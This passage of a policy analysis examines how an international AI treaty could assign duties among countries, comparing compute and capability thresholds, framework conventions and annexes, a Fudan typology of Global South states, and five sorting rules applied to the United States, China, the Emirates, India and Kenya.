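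Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took less compute than the European threshold of 10²⁵, while training OpenAI's GPT-5, a model of similar capability, took well over that amount. A treaty with the same threshold would have bound the American developer but not the Chinese one, even without an exemption for China. The estimate for GPT-5 would have to be more than six times too high to change this result.

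Lowering the line every year would fix this, but it could also extend the rule to much smaller developers. OpenAI used about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3 in 2020. In the fast case, the line would fall to about a seventh of that amount after three years, and many universities and young companies could cross it, including some in India and Kenya. A rule designed for a handful of giant companies would then start to burden the countries it was meant to spare.

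Regulators could instead define the line by capability, such as the ability to carry out a complete cyberattack unaided. Better training methods would not erode that line. But a developer usually learns what a model can do only after training it, and test results depend on how hard the evaluators try to draw out its abilities. Governments would also have to trust whoever ran the tests, and China and the United States would hardly accept classification by each other's laboratories.

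Compute and capability thresholds can work together. Developers would have to announce any training run above a low compute threshold and submit the model for a short test. The expensive duties, such as maintaining strong security and getting permission to release, would begin only if the model exceeded the capability threshold. For a student project, a university would then have to file a form and perhaps spend an afternoon on testing.

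Someone still has to lower the compute threshold on time. The Montreal Protocol lets its parties tighten limits on chemicals it already covers through "adjustments", which bind every party about six months after formal notice, without new ratification. The amendment that would have given Belarus a Kyoto target did need ratification, and it never took effect. But even six months is long for AI, since China trails the United States by about that much. It would be safer to write a yearly reduction into the treaty and let the parties vote to stop it.

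### Conventions, annexes and tiers for AI

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, the legal scholars Villalobos and Maas propose a framework convention, in which states first agree on general duties and institutions, then fill in the details through later treaties called protocols. They favour a hybrid that also sets detailed obligations from the start wherever governments already agree. They would ban some systems outright, such as very advanced ones that could easily be misused.

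Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that the main weakness is delay. Kyoto took effect 11 years after the climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. The ozone treaties were an exception, as the Montreal Protocol took effect only four months after the general convention. To avoid a long wait, Villalobos and Maas would list the protocols that states had to negotiate, perhaps with deadlines.

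Their design would sort countries indirectly, without dividing them into tiers, because a state could join the convention and stay out of a protocol. A near-frontier state might then get a vote on the rules but skip the protocol on testing. To discourage this, they would make access to markets and some of the benefits of AI depend on compliance. The offer would be attractive to Kenya, but much less so to a country that builds its own models.

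In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026), two researchers at New York University, suggest a roadmap with six annexes, divided by subject. One would set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with risk categories and thresholds for disclosure. Another would pay for shared computing, regional centres and datasets in many languages, through a voluntary fund or a system of credits. The others concern false information, governments' use of AI, compatible regulations and the roles of international bodies.

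Separate annexes have an advantage over a single ranking of countries because a state could receive help under one annex and owe the full testing duty under another, just as India can be poor and have capable engineers. But Camelli and de Mooij do not set the disclosure thresholds, so their roadmap leaves open what each developer would have to do. They also want the roadmap to end in a negotiated text within 24 months, although they describe the UN dialogue as a non-negotiating format, so governments would first have to change the dialogue's purpose.

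Ullah and Sohail (2025) propose the plan closest to CBDR in *Regulating AI Across Borders*, published in a Pakistani law journal. They cite the climate principle by name and call for a binding treaty whose commitments would rise with a state's "capacity and technological level". General duties would apply to every state, and annexes would add rules for sensitive uses such as biometric surveillance and autonomous weapons. A Global AI Observatory would publish a yearly review of compliance, and a fund modelled on the Green Climate Fund would help poorer members.

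Ullah and Sohail also want developers of general-purpose AI to assess risks before release and accept audits afterwards. They do not make clear whether this duty would depend on the tier of the developer's home state. If it did not, their treaty would vary governments' burdens by tier but apply a common rule to dangerous models, which is a sensible combination. They also write that countries could join according to what they can manage, and cite the Paris Agreement as an example. That would bring back the weakness of pledges that each country sets for itself. The observatory might place states in tiers, but they do not assign it that job or define the boundaries between tiers.

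### The Fudan typology

Cai and Guan come closer to a method for placing countries. They rate the countries of the Global South as low, medium or medium-high in capability, using indicators of infrastructure, research, capital, skills and institutions. They then combine the rating with what each government wants from AI, which gives four types:

- Development-first countries, such as Kenya and Nigeria, treat AI mainly as a tool for farming, health care and schools.
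- Rule-balancing countries, such as Indonesia and Malaysia, prefer flexible regional guidelines.
- Sovereignty-shaping countries, such as India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, build their own computing centres and promote their own rules.
- External-embedding countries, such as many Pacific and Caribbean island states, mostly adopt rules written elsewhere.

Cai and Guan stress that a country's place can change and that countries can mix types. They want phased rules for countries with little capacity. They leave out a "high" category because hardly any country in the Global South comes close to the United States or China across the whole field. This choice is notable for two scholars at a Chinese university because it sets China apart from the developing countries with which it negotiates.

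The typology is meant to explain policy, and a treaty could not use all of it. It would be odd to give India heavier duties than Indonesia because India's government cares more about independence. The capability ratings are more useful, but they depend on what one measures. According to figures Cai and Guan quote, private AI investment in 2025 was 285.9 billion dollars in the United States, about 23 times China's 12.4 billion. A treaty that sorted states by investment would treat China as a minor player, although tests of its models put it only months behind the United States.

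### Five countries under five rules

The rules produce very different results for the United States, China, the United Arab Emirates, India and Kenya. The table applies each rule to a duty to test frontier models and comply with a limit on training. For this comparison, the fixed list is assumed to copy the climate lists of 1992, the income test to use the World Bank's high-income line, and the delay to give developing countries ten years, as in the ozone treaty.

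| Rule | United States | China | United Arab Emirates | India | Kenya | Likely objectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Bound | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | United States |
| Self-designation | Bound | Chooses | Chooses | Chooses | Chooses | United States |
| National income | Bound | Exempt on 2024 figures | Bound | Exempt | Exempt | United States, Emirates |
| Threshold of 10²⁵ operations | Bound | Bound for models above the line | Bound if a developer crosses it | Bound if a developer crosses it | Bound if a developer crosses it | China, perhaps India later |
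| Ten-year delay | Bound now | Bound in ten years | Bound in ten years | Bound in ten years | Bound in ten years | United States |

Every rule except the threshold would exempt China from the heavier obligations, at least at first. A new list for AI could name both China and the United States, but China would have to agree to be on it, and the list would not cover the next country to approach the frontier. If India got there in 2030, negotiators would have to find a way to add it, a problem that climate negotiators failed to solve at Kyoto.

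Sorting countries by income would assign duties almost backwards. The Emirates would owe the full duty without having built a frontier model, while China would owe nothing. China's income per head was about 13,700 dollars in 2024, just below the World Bank's high-income line of 13,935, so a small rise in income or a stronger currency could bring it under the full duty. A government should not gain or lose the right to train a dangerous model because of an exchange rate. Binding the Emirates would have some use, since they could otherwise attract companies that wanted to avoid limits.

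Income is a much better basis for deciding who pays. The United States and the United Arab Emirates would contribute, Kenya and India would receive money, and China would become a contributor before long. The Emirates might object to paying for a danger their companies did not create, but they could afford it.

Of the five, only the threshold binds a state because of what its developers do. It would barely affect Kenya. India's foreign minister has defended each nation's right to develop its own models, which suggests that India might support the threshold today but oppose it once an Indian company came near it. China's most likely objection is that the threshold would stop its developers while export controls still kept them short of chips. It could also object to foreign inspectors. In neither case would China be asking for lighter treatment as a poor country, and governments could address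 both objections without exempting anyone.

### Delays in years, gaps in months

Ten years is 17 to 30 times as long as the gap between Chinese and American AI developers. The ozone treaty could allow a ten-year delay because each extra tonne of CFCs did a little more damage, and the ozone layer could recover later. A near-frontier state that trained without limits for that long would build whatever an AI treaty was meant to prevent well before the delay ended.

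A shorter delay creates a conflict between safety and fairness. Suppose a follower is four months behind a leader that has stopped. With a three-month delay, the follower would still be a month behind when its own limit began, and its government could complain that the treaty kept it there. With a one-year delay, it would have eight months to train beyond the leader's level. Unless the drafters guess the gap exactly, a limit based only on a date either keeps the follower behind or lets it pass the leader.

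Article 5 of the ozone treaty suggests a solution, because it combined the delay with a ceiling. An AI treaty could give a trailing state five years to set up its inspectorate and laboratories, but end the delay as soon as one of its developers planned a model at the capability level where the leader had stopped. Kenya would probably get all five years, while China might get a few months and could catch up with the leader but not overtake it. China's government would have to report large training runs from the first day, since otherwise nobody would know when the delay had ended.
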